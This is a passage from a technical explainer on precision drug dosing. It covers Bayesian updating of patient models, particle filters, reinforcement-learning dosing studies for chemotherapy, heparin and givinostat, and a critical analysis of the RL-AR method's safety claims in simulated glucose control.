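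A fixed policy also repeats its mistakes, because new measurements can change the dose it gives but not the rule it uses to choose the dose. In the earlier insulin example, a program trained on confounded records gave 9 units to an insulin-sensitive patient with a glucose of 240 mg/dL, and the patient's glucose fell to 60. If the policy's state contains only the glucose reading, it will give 9 units again the next time this patient reaches 240.

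OGSRL's guardian would not necessarily prevent this, because a reading of 240 and a dose of 9 units could both be ordinary in the records. The patient's sensitivity is unusual, but it is not part of the state. The guardian also works only during training, so OGSRL has no mechanism to stop the next dose if a real patient drifts out of the supported region. Yan and colleagues contrast the guardian with shields, which intervene during treatment.

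Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out that a shared policy treats patients with the same observed state alike, even if they respond differently. Their benchmark, *MedGym*, which shares several authors with OGSRL, builds each simulated patient from one person's records and tests shared policies on simulated patients left out of training. The degree of personalisation materially affected performance in both of their settings, sepsis and acute low blood pressure.

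A developer can add earlier doses and responses to the state, so that the policy can distinguish a sensitive patient from a resistant one. But as the state includes more history, fewer recorded patients match it, so the data provide less support for any particular dose.

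## Updating the model from the patient's own measurements

The alternative to a fixed policy is to correct a model of the patient after every measurement and plan the next dose on the corrected model. This is Bayesian individualisation, named after Bayes' rule:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ is the patient's parameters, such as clearance, and y is the measurements. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution of parameters in the population model. The likelihood, p(y | θ), is how probable those measurements would be in a patient with parameters θ. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, p(θ | y), which is how plausible each set of parameters is for this patient given the measurements. The posterior becomes the prior for the next measurement.

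According to *Individualized dosing in the precision medicine era*, researchers first proposed updating a dosing model from the patient's own measurements in 1969, and this is now the most widely used form of model-informed dosing. In the usual routine, according to *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, staff give a first dose based on either the population model or a standard rule, then measure the drug level. Software uses the measurement to update the estimate and recommend the next dose, but the doctor decides what to give.

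### One reading under two priors

The infused drug from the earlier example has a therapeutic window of 10 to 20 mg/L. Typical clearance is 4 L/h and the pump infuses 60 mg/h, so the population model predicts a steady level of 15 mg/L. The measured level is 24 mg/L, with a measurement error of about 15% (0.15 on the log scale).

Taken at face value, the reading implies a clearance of 60/24, or 2.5 L/h. The updated estimate falls between that value and the typical one:

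ln CL_new = ln 4 + w × (ln 2.5 − ln 4), with w = ω² / (ω² + 0.15²)

The weight w depends on ω, the spread of log clearance between patients. An unusual reading probably reflects an unusual patient if clearance varies widely between patients, but is more likely to be a measurement error if clearance varies little.

| Spread between patients (ω) | Weight on the reading (w) | Updated clearance (L/h) | Predicted level at 60 mg/h (mg/L) | Chance that the true level is above 20 |
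|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 2.75 | 21.8 | 74% |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 3.46 | 17.3 | 4% |

With the narrower spread between patients, the model estimates that this patient's drug level is within the therapeutic window, although the measured level was well above it. That estimate would be reasonable if patients really were that similar. But if the modeller underestimated the spread, perhaps because the original trial enrolled very similar people, the prior is overconfident and causes the model to miss toxicity.

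The error carries over into the next dose. To reach 15 mg/L, a controller would choose 41 mg/h with the wider prior and 52 mg/h with the narrower one. If the patient's clearance is 2.5 L/h, 52 mg/h leads to a level of 20.8 mg/L, still above the window. More readings correct the narrower prior only slowly. If the pump stayed at 60 mg/h and every reading were 24 mg/L, the model would not predict a level above 20 mg/L until the fourth reading, or the fourth day with daily blood tests.

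The check on prediction errors described earlier would have given a warning. Under the narrow prior, the reading is 2.6 standard deviations from the forecast, and a gap that large should occur in only about one patient in 100. A controller should run this check before it updates the model, because the update shifts the model toward the reading and removes much of the discrepancy.

### Why a safety bound needs the whole distribution

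Much dosing software keeps only the peak of the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. This can be adequate in the middle of a wide therapeutic window, but not near its edge.

Suppose the drug works better at higher levels, so the controller should use the highest safe rate. With the wider prior, the best estimate of clearance is 2.75 L/h, and a rate of 55 mg/h gives a predicted level of 20 mg/L, exactly at the limit. The true clearance is equally likely to be above or below the estimate, so this rate has a 50% chance of taking the patient over the limit. To reduce the chance to 5%, the controller has to target 16 mg/L, at 44 mg/h. For 1%, the target is 14.6 mg/L, at 40 mg/h. The best estimate of clearance is the same in all three cases, so the controller needs the spread around it to set the safety margin.

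Before the reading, the spread was more than twice as large, so a 1% limit would have meant aiming for just under 10 mg/L, which is below the window.

In this example, the posterior for log clearance is a bell curve, so its centre and spread describe it fully. More complicated models can produce lopsided posteriors. Maier shows that the most probable parameter values (the MAP estimate) do not necessarily lead to the most probable outcome. Approximating the posterior with a bell curve centred on the MAP estimate does not reliably fix this, and can give the wrong probabilities for dangerous outcomes.

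Data assimilation, a set of methods for combining a running model with incoming measurements, can keep the whole distribution. One such method, the particle filter, starts with many simulated versions of the patient, called particles, each with its own parameters drawn from the population model. After each measurement, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that measurement given the particle's parameters. In the example, a particle with a clearance of 2.5 L/h predicts the reading exactly, while one with a clearance of 4 L/h ends up with less than 1% as much weight. To estimate the risk of a dose, the program simulates it on every particle and adds up the weights of those it harms.

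### Replanning chemotherapy after each cycle

Maier, Hartung and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology*, tested the difference on 1,000 virtual patients receiving paclitaxel. Each patient received six doses, three weeks apart, with neutrophil counts on days 1 and 15 of each cycle. Doctors grade a fall in neutrophils from 0 (none) to 4 (life-threatening), and the programs aimed for grades 1 to 3.

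The first program used the MAP estimate and chose the dose whose predicted lowest count scored best. In the first cycle, 10.5% of patients had a grade 4 fall. This share dropped to 7.4% in the second cycle but reached 23.5% by the sixth, even though the program had more data on each patient by then. A version that aimed for a fixed count of 1 billion cells per litre, twice the grade 4 limit, did worse, with the share rising from 22% to 41.5%.

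The second program used a particle filter with 100 particles and chose the dose that minimised

⅓ × P(grade 0) + ⅔ × P(grade 4)

It considerably reduced both grades in the later cycles. This supports using the full distribution, but the two programs also scored outcomes differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty.

Both programs planned only one cycle ahead, which is a weakness when a drug gradually exhausts the bone marrow. RL can plan over the whole treatment. Maier and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible courses of treatment, running more simulations for the promising doses. The reward was 1 for grades 1 to 3, −1 for grade 0 and −2 for grade 4. The search produced a lookup table with a dose for each of about 125,000 patient states. Each state combines the patient's sex, age, baseline neutrophil count and grades so far.

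The table does not change during treatment, so Maier and colleagues combined it with the particle filter in two ways. First, the program grades a patient on the lowest count estimated from the particles rather than on the day 15 count, which often misses the low point. Second, it repeats the tree search before each dose, starting from the patient's current state and using simulated patients drawn from that patient's posterior.

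In this test, combining RL with the particle filter worked about as well as using the particle filter alone. Maier and colleagues expect RL to help more when effects are delayed longer or treatment has several goals.

They also tried giving the improved grades to the original table without repeating the search. Grade 0 became less common, but grade 4 did not. The original table included a correction for errors in the day 15 counts, which was no longer needed once the improved grades removed those errors. A developer who improves the patient estimate may therefore have to retrain the policy too.

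These tests are limited because the virtual patients came from the programs' own model. The combined search saves computing time by concentrating on doses that the population plan rated highly, but it may hardly try the dose that a very unusual patient needs.

### Heparin and givinostat

*Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Heparin Dosing* (He and Mintz, 2023) addresses a case where doctors cannot measure the drug itself and must infer how much is still active from aPTT, the clotting time. Heparin's half-life is usually 60 to 90 minutes but can range from 30 minutes to two and a half hours. The program therefore has to estimate how much heparin is in the body and how fast the patient clears it at the same time.

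He and Mintz estimate both by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the readings most probable. The program then generates several scenarios for the patient, weights them by how well they fit the readings, and chooses a sequence of doses that accounts for all of them rather than only the best fit. It repeats this as new test results arrive. In a simulation of 25 intensive-care patients, the best version kept aPTT in range 87.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a standard weight-based protocol.

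He and Mintz prove that the doses approach the optimum as measurements accumulate. This result is less reassuring about the first day, when a patient tested every four to six hours provides only four to six readings.

De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much individual dosing could improve treatment with givinostat, an experimental drug for polycythaemia vera, a blood cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many cells. For a complete response, platelets, white cells and haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) must all be within their target ranges. An agent chooses a dose of 50 to 200 mg a day for each 28-day cycle, and pauses treatment if toxicity is severe.

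De Carlo and colleagues trained one Q-learning agent on 98 virtual patients together, and then a separate agent for each of the 98. They compared both approaches with the protocol planned for a clinical trial:

| Dosing rule | Complete response after 8 months | Patients with severe toxicity | Median days to a stable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial protocol | 79% | 12% | 105 |
| One agent for everyone | 75% | 44% | 99 |
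| One agent per patient | 93% | 0% | 47 |

On ten new groups of virtual patients, the shared agent again had a higher rate of severe toxicity than the protocol (40% against 14%). It started patients on 150 or 200 mg a day instead of 100.

The individual agents' results are closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because each agent trained on an exact model of its own patient, with no unexplained variation, and had nothing left to learn from measurements. The comparison with the shared agent is also uneven, because the penalties for severe toxicity differed. De Carlo and colleagues softened the shared agent's penalty after the original led to doses too low to work well, but they kept the original for the individual agents.

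Much of the individual agents' advantage came from choosing the right starting dose. In practice, the starting dose comes before any measurement of the patient's response, so it depends on the prior.

### Improving the prior from one patient to the next

Maier proposes a hierarchical method for improving the prior by learning from each patient treated. The method treats the population's typical clearance as uncertain too, and gives it a distribution. After each patient's treatment, the program updates this distribution and uses it as the starting point for the next patient. The program needs only a summary of each patient's estimates, so hospitals could contribute without sharing the underlying records.

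Suppose the typical clearance is thought to be 4 L/h, with a log uncertainty of 0.2, and patients vary around it with a spread of 0.3. One patient whose reading implies 2.5 L/h lowers the estimate of the typical clearance to about 3.5 L/h. This estimate moves less than the patient's own because the low clearance may be specific to this patient. After 20 patients whose readings imply an average of 3 L/h, the estimate of the typical clearance would be about 3.1 L/h. However, badly timed samples can leave a bias in place even after 100 patients, as Maier's earlier test with paclitaxel showed.

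This kind of learning is most useful when treatment is too short for individual updating. *Evaluating and Improving Neonatal Gentamicin Pharmacokinetic Models* tested six published models of the antibiotic gentamicin on data from 475 babies at nine US sites, then refitted the best four. Most gentamicin courses last less than 48 hours, so the population estimate largely determines how quickly a baby reaches the target level. The choice of model matters less once the baby's own samples are available.

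This kind of updating is not yet close to routine use. *Mechanistic Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Drug Therapy*, a review from August 2026, describes continuous learning across institutions as a future prospect.

### When the prior does not fit the patient

Even a good population model can be a poor prior for an unusual patient. The simplest remedy is to increase the prior's spread so that the patient's readings count for more, but errors in those readings then count for more too.

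Suppose the patient in the worked example has the typical clearance of 4 L/h, and the reading was 24 mg/L only because drug left in the infusion line contaminated the sample. With no prior, a controller aiming for 15 mg/L would cut the rate to 37.5 mg/h, and the level would fall to 9.4 mg/L, below the window. With a prior spread of 0.3, the level would fall to 10.3 mg/L. With a spread of 0.1, it would fall only to 13 mg/L, so the narrow prior that hid toxicity earlier would protect this patient from the false reading.

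Another remedy is to run several models in parallel and weight each by how well it fits the patient's readings. If the controller starts by giving the two priors in the example equal weight, a genuine reading of 24 raises the weight of the wider one to about 86%. The combined prediction is then 21.2 mg/L, which correctly puts the patient above the window.

In *Evaluation of a model averaging algorithm for model-informed precision dosing*, Witta and Wicha (2026) tested model averaging with six models of a hypothetical drug. The models differed only in typical clearance, from 1 to 32 L/h. The researchers simulated 1,000 patients from each model and used two drug levels after the fourth dose to predict those after the sixth. The median absolute error was 11.4% for the best single model and 25.7% for the worst. Averaging all six models gave an error of 9.5%, about the same as refitting a model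 to the whole mixed population.

Averaging worked well when the models had opposite biases. The two models with the lowest and highest clearances predicted poorly on their own, but their average had a median error of 0.09%. When every model in a combination predicted levels that were too low, the average was also too low, by 4 to 8%. Published models could share a bias if they were all built on data from similar patients.

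The method also helps least at the start of treatment. Before the first measurement, the models normally get equal weight because there are no data from the patient to distinguish them. In Witta and Wicha's further simulations, sparse samples from the first dose gave worse forecasts than samples from the fourth, and the models' opposite biases cancelled less reliably.

Some weighting schemes use only the distance between predictions and readings, which in this study favoured models with a very large spread between patients. Such models can fit almost any reading, so these schemes risk overfitting.

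Witta and Wicha found that a wrong spread had little effect overall, with median absolute errors between 9.4% and 11.3%. This need not contradict the worked example, because their virtual patients each had two fairly accurate readings, and a median shows little about the few patients who are far from typical, who are the ones an overconfident prior puts at risk.

### A few readings and many parameters

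A common objection to individual updating is that a few readings cannot determine all of a model's parameters. The reading of 24 mg/L, for instance, contains no information about the drug's volume of distribution, because volume does not affect the steady level. The updated model therefore keeps the population's value for volume.

Sparse data can even lead researchers to choose the wrong equations. A two-compartment model describes vancomycin best, but *Bayesian model-guided antimicrobial therapy in pediatrics* notes that many studies used a one-compartment model because they took too few samples to detect the second compartment. It argues that sparse sampling makes sense only when knowledge from more intensively sampled studies supplies the missing information.

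The reading does not determine every parameter in the patient's model, but a controller does not always need them all. To adjust a steady infusion, it needs clearance, which can be estimated from the reading. A problem arises when the controller switches to a kind of dose that depends on a parameter it has not learned. For example, the peak drug concentration after a single rapid injection depends on the volume of distribution, and the reading gives no information about this patient's volume.

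A full posterior at least preserves this uncertainty. The simulated glucose patient described earlier responded to insulin more strongly but more slowly than the model predicted, so the early readings could be explained by either a weak response or a slow one. A particle filter could keep both explanations, whereas a MAP estimate would keep only one, and the controller could then use the filter's output to choose a second dose that was safe under either. The filter can keep the slow explanation only if the prior allows for it, so fixing the speed of insulin action in advance removes this protection.

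### Doses that both treat and inform

Because readings are scarce, it matters how much each one reveals, which can depend on the dose. In control theory, dual control means choosing actions both to steer the system and to learn about it.

The two purposes conflict when the model's important features show up only at higher doses. They do not conflict in the worked example, because the measurement error is proportional to the drug level, so clearance can be estimated equally well at any infusion rate.

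This example uses the earlier drug whose elimination approaches a ceiling and assumes that its therapeutic window is also 10 to 20 mg/L. The controller does not know whether elimination has this ceiling or clearance is constant at 4.25 L/h. The last column shows how many readings, each with a 15% error, are needed for the two predictions to differ by at least two standard errors.

| Infusion rate (mg/h) | Level if clearance is constant (mg/L) | Level if there is a ceiling (mg/L) | Readings needed |
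|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 25 |
| 60 | 14.1 | 17.1 | 3 |
| 80 | 18.8 | 26.7 | 1 |

A rate of 80 mg/h would show soonest whether the ceiling exists, but if it does, the drug level would rise far above the window. At 40 mg/h, the patient is safe from overdose, but the controller learns almost nothing. The best choice is 60 mg/h, which keeps the level inside the window in both cases and distinguishes between them after three readings. A controller that looked only at the next level would have no reason to consider those three readings.

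Full dual control would plan each dose while anticipating how future readings will change the posterior. The controller would have to plan over every possible posterior as well as every possible patient condition, and He and Mintz note that problems of this kind are often too large to solve effectively. Most programs therefore learn only as a side effect of treatment. The MAP and particle-filter programs in the chemotherapy study looked one cycle ahead, so they ignored the value of information for later cycles. The tree search could account for some of that value, because later doses in its simulations depend on earlier results. But it weighted each cycle half as much as the one before, which limited the value of learning early.

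Taking a blood sample at a better time is often a safer way to learn about a patient than trying a more aggressive dose. In the chemotherapy simulations, blood counts on day 12 gave a more accurate estimate of the grade than counts on day 15, with no change in treatment.

During treatment, Maier and colleagues' programs always gave the dose they rated best, and explored only in the simulator. Their tree search adds a bonus to the estimated value of doses it has rarely tried, and they suggest a more cautious bonus if the system goes on to learn from real patients. Suppose a patient state has come up 1,000 times and one dose has been tried there 20 times. For rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the simulator's bonus is √(1000/21), or 6.9, while the cautious one is √(2 ln 1000 / 20), or 0.83. The smaller bonus would lead to fewer risky trials, but it still depends only on how often the dose has been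 tried, so the system would need a separate safety bound to rule out doses that are rarely tried because they are dangerous.

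## Combining a constrained controller with a learning agent

To enforce a safety bound, a controller has to forecast what each dose will do, and the patient model behind the forecast may be wrong. An RL agent that learns directly from the patient's responses doesn't depend on that model, but its first doses are close to random. RL with Adaptive Regularization (RL-AR), which Tian and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, runs a constrained controller and an RL agent side by side and gives the patient a weighted average of their doses:

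a = β(s) × a_reg + (1 − β(s)) × a_rl

Here a_reg is the controller's dose, a_rl is the agent's dose, and β(s) is a weight between 0 and 1 that can vary with the state s. The weight starts close to 1, so the combined dose is at first close to the controller's, and it falls as the agent improves. Unlike the Bayesian methods, RL-AR never corrects its patient model and instead uses what it learns about the patient to update only the agent and the weight.

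The method first appeared in a preprint, *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Control Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues, 2024), under the name RL-ACR. That version used a single weight for all states. Its tests also differed from those in the published version, and some are more informative.

### The constrained controller

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC). At each step it searches for the sequence of N doses that minimises

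J(s₀, a₀) + J(s₁, a₁) + … + J(s_{N−1}, a_{N−1}) + J_N(s_N)

subject to s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k), g(s_k) ≥ 0, and every dose being within its limits. J is a cost, such as the squared distance of glucose from its target, and J_N is the cost of the final state. The function f is the estimated patient model, and g(s_k) ≥ 0 is the safety bound, for instance that glucose minus 70 must not be negative. The controller gives only the first dose of the sequence and plans again ten minutes later from the new reading.

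In the simpler of the two glucose tasks, insulin is the only drug and N is 100, which gives the controller a horizon of almost 17 hours. The other task adds glucagon, and N is only 20, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. This horizon is short for insulin, because in that task's simulated patient, insulin's effect on the movement of glucose out of the blood takes more than five hours to fade to 37% of its value, although it takes under two hours in the estimated model.

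The safety bound applies to the forecast, and the patient's actual glucose may differ from it. Suppose glucose is 250 mg/dL, no meal is on the way, and the controller can give any single dose that keeps its forecast at or above 70. The simulated patient in the insulin-only task responds 33% more strongly in total than the model predicts, so the largest permitted dose would lower this patient's glucose to 46. To keep actual glucose above 70, the controller would have to keep its forecast above 96.

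Replanning every ten minutes corrects only part of this error, because the controller still has to use its own model to estimate how much insulin is active.

A cautious cost function can compensate. In the preprint's glucose task, the penalty for being above 6 mmol/L (108 mg/dL) is 3,000 times the square of the excess, while the penalty for being below that level is about 50 million per mmol/L. A reading of 270 mg/dL is therefore penalized about as much as one that is 0.1 mg/dL below 108. Tian and colleagues report that with these penalties, the controller gave only small doses of insulin and handled the rise after a meal poorly. They want the learning agent to recover the lost performance.

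### The learning agent

The agent uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm. One neural network, the actor, takes the patient's state and produces a bell curve over doses, and the program samples a dose from that curve. Two other networks, the critics, each estimate a dose's long-term value, Q(s, a). After every step, the program stores the state, the dose, the reward, the next state and the controller's proposal in a replay buffer, then trains on 256 stored steps drawn at random.

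Training moves each critic's estimate towards

r + γ × [min(Q₁, Q₂) − α ln π(a′ | s′)]

where both critics score a dose a′ that the actor samples in the next state s′. Taking the lower of the two scores counteracts the overestimates that make rare doses look too good. The last term is a bonus for variety. It is larger when the sampled dose was improbable, so it favours an actor that keeps its options spread out, and α sets its size. Tian and colleagues also tried TD3, a similar algorithm without the bonus, and found that SAC reached a higher return sooner.

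SAC is an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn from doses that its own policy did not choose. RL-AR requires this because the patient always receives the mixture rather than the agent's dose.

The agent starts with no built-in model of physiology. In the insulin-only task, each critic has 67,329 adjustable parameters, while a patient dosed every ten minutes provides 144 new steps a day. Training begins after 256 steps, or about 43 hours. Until then, an untrained network generates the agent's proposals, and only the weight β limits their effect.

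### What the patient receives

Suppose the controller proposes 1 unit of insulin and the agent proposes 5. The controller's starting weight is at least 0.999, so the patient receives at most 1.004 units. If the weight falls to 0.5, the dose is 3 units. The table also shows the reverse case, and how much of the agent's random variation reaches the patient if the agent's proposed doses have a standard deviation of 1 unit.

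| β | Controller 1, agent 5 | Controller 5, agent 1 | Standard deviation of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 1.004 units | 4.996 units | 0.001 units |
| 0.75 | 2 units | 4 units | 0.25 units |
| 0.5 | 3 units | 3 units | 0.5 units |

A high weight on the controller protects the patient from a bad agent but not from a bad controller. If the controller's model is wrong and it outputs a dangerous dose of 5 units, a weight of 0.999 passes on almost all of that dose.

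RL-AR also does not check the mixture against the safety bound. Suppose this patient can safely take at most 2 units. The controller's dose of 1 unit is within that limit, and so is the mixture as long as β is at least 0.75. If β is 0.5, the patient gets 3 units. The algorithm would not stop this dose, because the constraint g(s) ≥ 0 applies only to the controller's plan.

The starting weight also limits what the critics can learn. At 0.999, nearly all of the agent's exploration disappears before it reaches the patient, so the early doses are about as safe as the controller's. But the critics' training data then contain almost no variation in dose apart from the controller's own changes. Any estimate of whether 5 units would be better than 1 has to be extrapolated from doses near 1. Offline RL has the same weakness with doses missing from the records, though here the patient keeps supplying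 new data as the doses slowly change.

### How the weight falls

A small neural network, which Tian and colleagues call the focus module, produces the weight. Before treatment, the developer trains it to output at least 0.999 in every state. Once learning starts, each update moves the weight in the direction that raises the lower of the critics' value estimates for the mixed dose.

For a single dose, the direction of that movement depends on

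(slope of Q with dose) × (a_reg − a_rl)

If the critics estimate that each extra unit would add 2 points of future reward, the product in the example is 2 × (1 − 5), or −8, and the weight falls. If each extra unit would instead reduce it by 2 points, the product is +8 and the weight rises. The focus module's learning rate is 60 times smaller than the actor's and 200 times smaller than the critics', which gives the agent time to improve before its doses receive much weight.

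Tian and colleagues describe the controller as receiving more weight in states that the agent has seldom experienced. However, the algorithm does not count visits, and they acknowledge that the formula does not consider experience explicitly. The behaviour is a side effect of training, because states that occur often in the replay buffer influence the focus module more. Updating a neural network for one state also changes its outputs for others, so the controller's weight could fall in a state the patient has never been in.

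In the published version, the weight depends on the state, partly to make learning steadier. In five runs of the insulin-only task, returns rose more steadily with this weight than with a single weight for all states, although both kinds of weight reached zero after roughly the same number of steps.

A weight that varies with the state offers limited protection, because the state contains only the glucose reading, its recent change and the time since the meal. Suppose a patient has eaten a hundred ordinary breakfasts and then develops a fever that makes insulin less effective. The readings may still look like those of a normal day, so the focus module can give the agent its usual influence. Insulin needs also vary considerably from night to night in the same person, but Tian and colleagues' simulated patients keep the same parameters throughout.

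### What the theorems guarantee

The mathematical results compare RL-AR's mixture with the controller's policy and with the best possible policy. Lemma 1 shows that the average mixed dose is the one that minimises

(a − mean of a_rl)² + λ × (a − a_reg)², with λ = β / (1 − β)

when the agent's doses follow a bell curve (for several drugs, the formula scales each distance by the agent's variance). At a weight of 0.999, λ is 999, so moving away from the controller costs 999 times as much as moving away from the agent. At 0.5, λ is 1. This explains the word "regularization", a general term for a penalty that holds a learner close to something already trusted.

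Theorem 1 limits how much expected return the patient can lose when the mixture replaces the controller's dose:

|V_mix(s) − V_reg(s)| ≤ |S| × [(1 − γ)L_R + γL_P R_max] / (1 − γ)² × (1 − β(s)) × Δa

Δa is the gap between the two proposed doses, |S| is the number of states, and R_max is the largest absolute reward. L_R and L_P limit how fast the reward and the transition probabilities can change with the dose. The theorem therefore assumes a finite number of states and a response with no sudden jumps. The formula uses the weight β only in the current state, but the return also depends on every later dose. If β were 1 now and 0.5 an hour from now, the right-hand side would be zero even though the two returns could differ. For the bound to hold in general, β must be the lowest weight, and Δa the largest gap, over all the states the patient might reach.

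The bound is also very loose for glucose. The discount γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between −100,000 and 0, so two returns can differ by at most 10 million. The reward does not depend directly on the dose, so L_R is zero. With a gap of 4 units and a weight of 0.999, the right-hand side is about 4 million × |S| × L_P. The theorem therefore adds no information once |S| × L_P exceeds about 2.5. Counting only whole glucose values from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL gives |S| = 991.

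Theorem 2 states that each update of the weight improves the expected return or leaves it unchanged, if the program stores a separate, exact value for every state. Tian and colleagues found that the improvement was not strictly steady when they used neural networks. Theorem 3 states that the mixture converges to the best policy if there is a single best policy and the agent learns it. The weight then goes to zero, because adding any of the controller's dose would move the mixture away from that policy.

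This convergence removes the controller's constraint. Once training succeeds, the patient receives doses from an RL policy that never had a hard safety bound of its own. The return that policy maximises can trade low glucose against high glucose. Under the Magni risk function, ignoring the discount, a 50% chance of an hour at 54 mg/dL carries about the same expected penalty as seven certain hours at 180 mg/dL.

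None of the theorems bounds the probability that glucose crosses a safety limit during or after learning. The case for RL-AR's safety rests on the controller's constraints, the high starting weight and the simulations.

### Failures during training

The published tests count failures in the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs. Each glucose episode simulates a patient's response to a meal. Tian and colleagues compared RL-AR with its two components and three other methods:

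- Residual policy learning (RPL) has an RL agent learn a correction and applies it directly to the MPC dose, with no weight to hold the correction down.
- Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits expected safety cost and the size of each policy update, but has to learn from experience which doses are costly.
- SEditor trains a second policy to edit doses that might be unsafe. This editor also has to learn what is unsafe.

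Neither RL-AR nor MPC on its own failed in either glucose task. SAC on its own failed in an average of 19.0 of the 100 episodes with insulin only and 59.4 with insulin and glucagon. SAC's failures show that careless exploration can harm the simulated patients. They are weak evidence for RL-AR, because MPC also had no failures and does not learn.

RL-AR also has more information than SAC in this comparison, because its controller starts with a patient model. In the preprint, Tian and colleagues addressed this by first training SAC and CPO on the estimated model. The table shows failures in 100 episodes for the dosing task and, for comparison, four mechanical tasks. MPC and RL-ACR had no failures in any of the five tasks.

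| Task | SAC | SAC, pretrained | CPO | CPO, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, two hormones | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swinging up a two-link arm | 69 | 1 | 73 | 1 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 2 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 22 | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 100 | 21 | 100 | 2 |

Pretraining removed most failures in the mechanical tasks, with one clear exception, but it removed none in the glucose task. A policy that suits the estimated patient can still be wrong for the actual one, and SAC continues to sample doses at random after pretraining. So access to a patient model was not enough to make these learners safe. MPC instead uses its model to forecast the outcome of each plan and reject any that would cross the bound.

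Learning improved control. In the preprint's glucose task, MPC kept glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL for 67% of the time and RL-ACR for 76%. RL-ACR also used less of the two hormones. The gain is useful, but the MPC controller's cost function strongly discouraged insulin, and a better-tuned controller might have closed part of the gap. The published comparison also lacks an MPC controller that updates its patient model from the readings, which would be the most useful comparison for a developer choosing between RL-AR and Bayesian individualisation.

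### When the model misleads the controller

Tian and colleagues report that RL-AR stayed safe "even with more than 60% parameter mismatches". That figure refers to single parameters. In the insulin-only task, the parameter differences largely cancel, as shown earlier, so insulin's total effect is only 33% stronger than the model predicts.

In the two-hormone task, the mismatch between the model and the simulated patient is in the less dangerous direction. In the model, insulin moves glucose out of the blood, disposes of it in the tissues and suppresses its release by the liver. Based on the listed parameters, the same steady insulin level has a weaker effect in the simulated patient than in the model, by 66% for movement out of the blood, 81% for disposal and 44% for release. Glucagon's total effect is about 70% stronger in the simulated patient, though slower. A controller that relies on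 the model will therefore tend to leave glucose too high. The absence of failures shows little about what would happen to a patient who is much more sensitive to insulin than expected.

In a separate test, Tian and colleagues did include more sensitive patients. They varied p2, the rate at which insulin's action fades, and n, the rate at which insulin leaves the plasma, while the controller kept its original model. RL-AR had failures when p2 and n were both at most 37.5% of the model's values. The researchers traced all of these failures to errors the controller made because its model was wrong. In the main test, p2 was at 35% of the model's value, which is within the range where failures occurred, but n was at 71%, well above that range.

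The mismatch at that boundary depends on p3, the rate at which insulin's action builds up. If p3 has the model's value, insulin's total effect is 7.1 times the effect used in the controller's calculations. If p3 is a third of that value, as in the main test, the effect is 2.4 times as strong as in those calculations. In the second case, a single dose meant to lower glucose from 250 to 110 mg/dL would lower it to about 36 mg/dL.

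Differences of this size occur in people, so the failures could occur with a plausible patient. In Castagna and colleagues' study, the adult who needed the least insulin overnight received less than a third of the average. Sensitivity may not explain all of this difference, and a sensible developer would scale the model to the patient's usual dose before starting.

When the controller failed in these tests, the weight fell rapidly and the agent's better policy took over. When the controller did well, the weight fell more slowly because the agent had more trouble finding a clearly better policy. This is sensible for a learning system, but it means that RL-AR moved away from a dangerous controller fastest after failures had already occurred, and in a patient, the first failure could be a seizure.

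### How far the tests support single-life safety

Tian and colleagues present RL-AR as a method for single-life settings, and the results support part of this claim. In the main glucose tests, RL-AR avoided failures from the first episode, so it learned without harming the simulated patient.

Each later episode starts with the patient back in a steady state. What the agent has learned and the value of the weight carry over, but the insulin from the last episode does not, so the reset removes the condition that leads to insulin stacking. At three meals a day, 100 meals would take about 33 days, and many of them would begin while earlier insulin was still active. In the insulin-only patient, about 23% of a dose's effect is still to come after five hours, so a patient who takes insulin for breakfast at 8 am would still have that much left at a 1 pm lunch.

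In the insulin-only task, the episodes also repeat the same meal in the same patient. Even if each episode were an independent test, 500 without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.6% per meal, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a patient would almost certainly have at least one failure within a year. More episodes with the same simulated patient would tighten this limit only for that patient.

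A fairer test would simulate a patient continuously for weeks, with meals of different sizes, missed meals, exercise and illness. It would repeat this for hundreds of patients drawn from a population model, including the most sensitive ones, and count how many had at least one unsafe episode.

### What counted as a failure

The meaning of "no failures" depends on where the line is. The published paper defines failure as crossing a predefined safety bound but gives no figure for glucose. The reward offers a clue. Between 10 and 1,000 mg/dL the agent receives the ordinary Magni penalty, and outside that range it receives −100,000:

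| Glucose (mg/dL) | Reward per step, insulin-only task |
|---|---|
| 70 | −2.2 |
| 54 | −4.3 |
| 30 | −12 |
| 11 | −33 |
| 9 | −100,000 |

In the pole-balancing task, the extreme penalty also begins where the cart leaves its track, which Tian and colleagues count as a failure. The failure bounds for glucose were therefore plausibly 10 and 1,000 mg/dL, but the paper does not confirm this. If so, an episode in which glucose fell to 30 mg/dL would count as safe, although that is far below the clinical threshold of 54. The published count of zero therefore does not show that there were no episodes of clinically serious low glucose.

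The preprint defines failure more clearly. A glucose episode failed if the level fell below 3 mmol/L (54 mg/dL) or rose above 25 mmol/L (450 mg/dL). The lower limit matches the clinical definition of serious low glucose, so RL-ACR's zero failures in 100 episodes are better evidence than the published figure. However, they come from one simulated patient, and the mismatch was the less dangerous kind if the parameters were the same as in the published two-hormone task. SAC failed in all 100 of the preprint's glucose episodes but in 59.4 of the published two-hormone ones. A wider failure bound in the published version would explain some of that difference, but the reward also changed between versions, so the comparison does not show whether the bound was wider.

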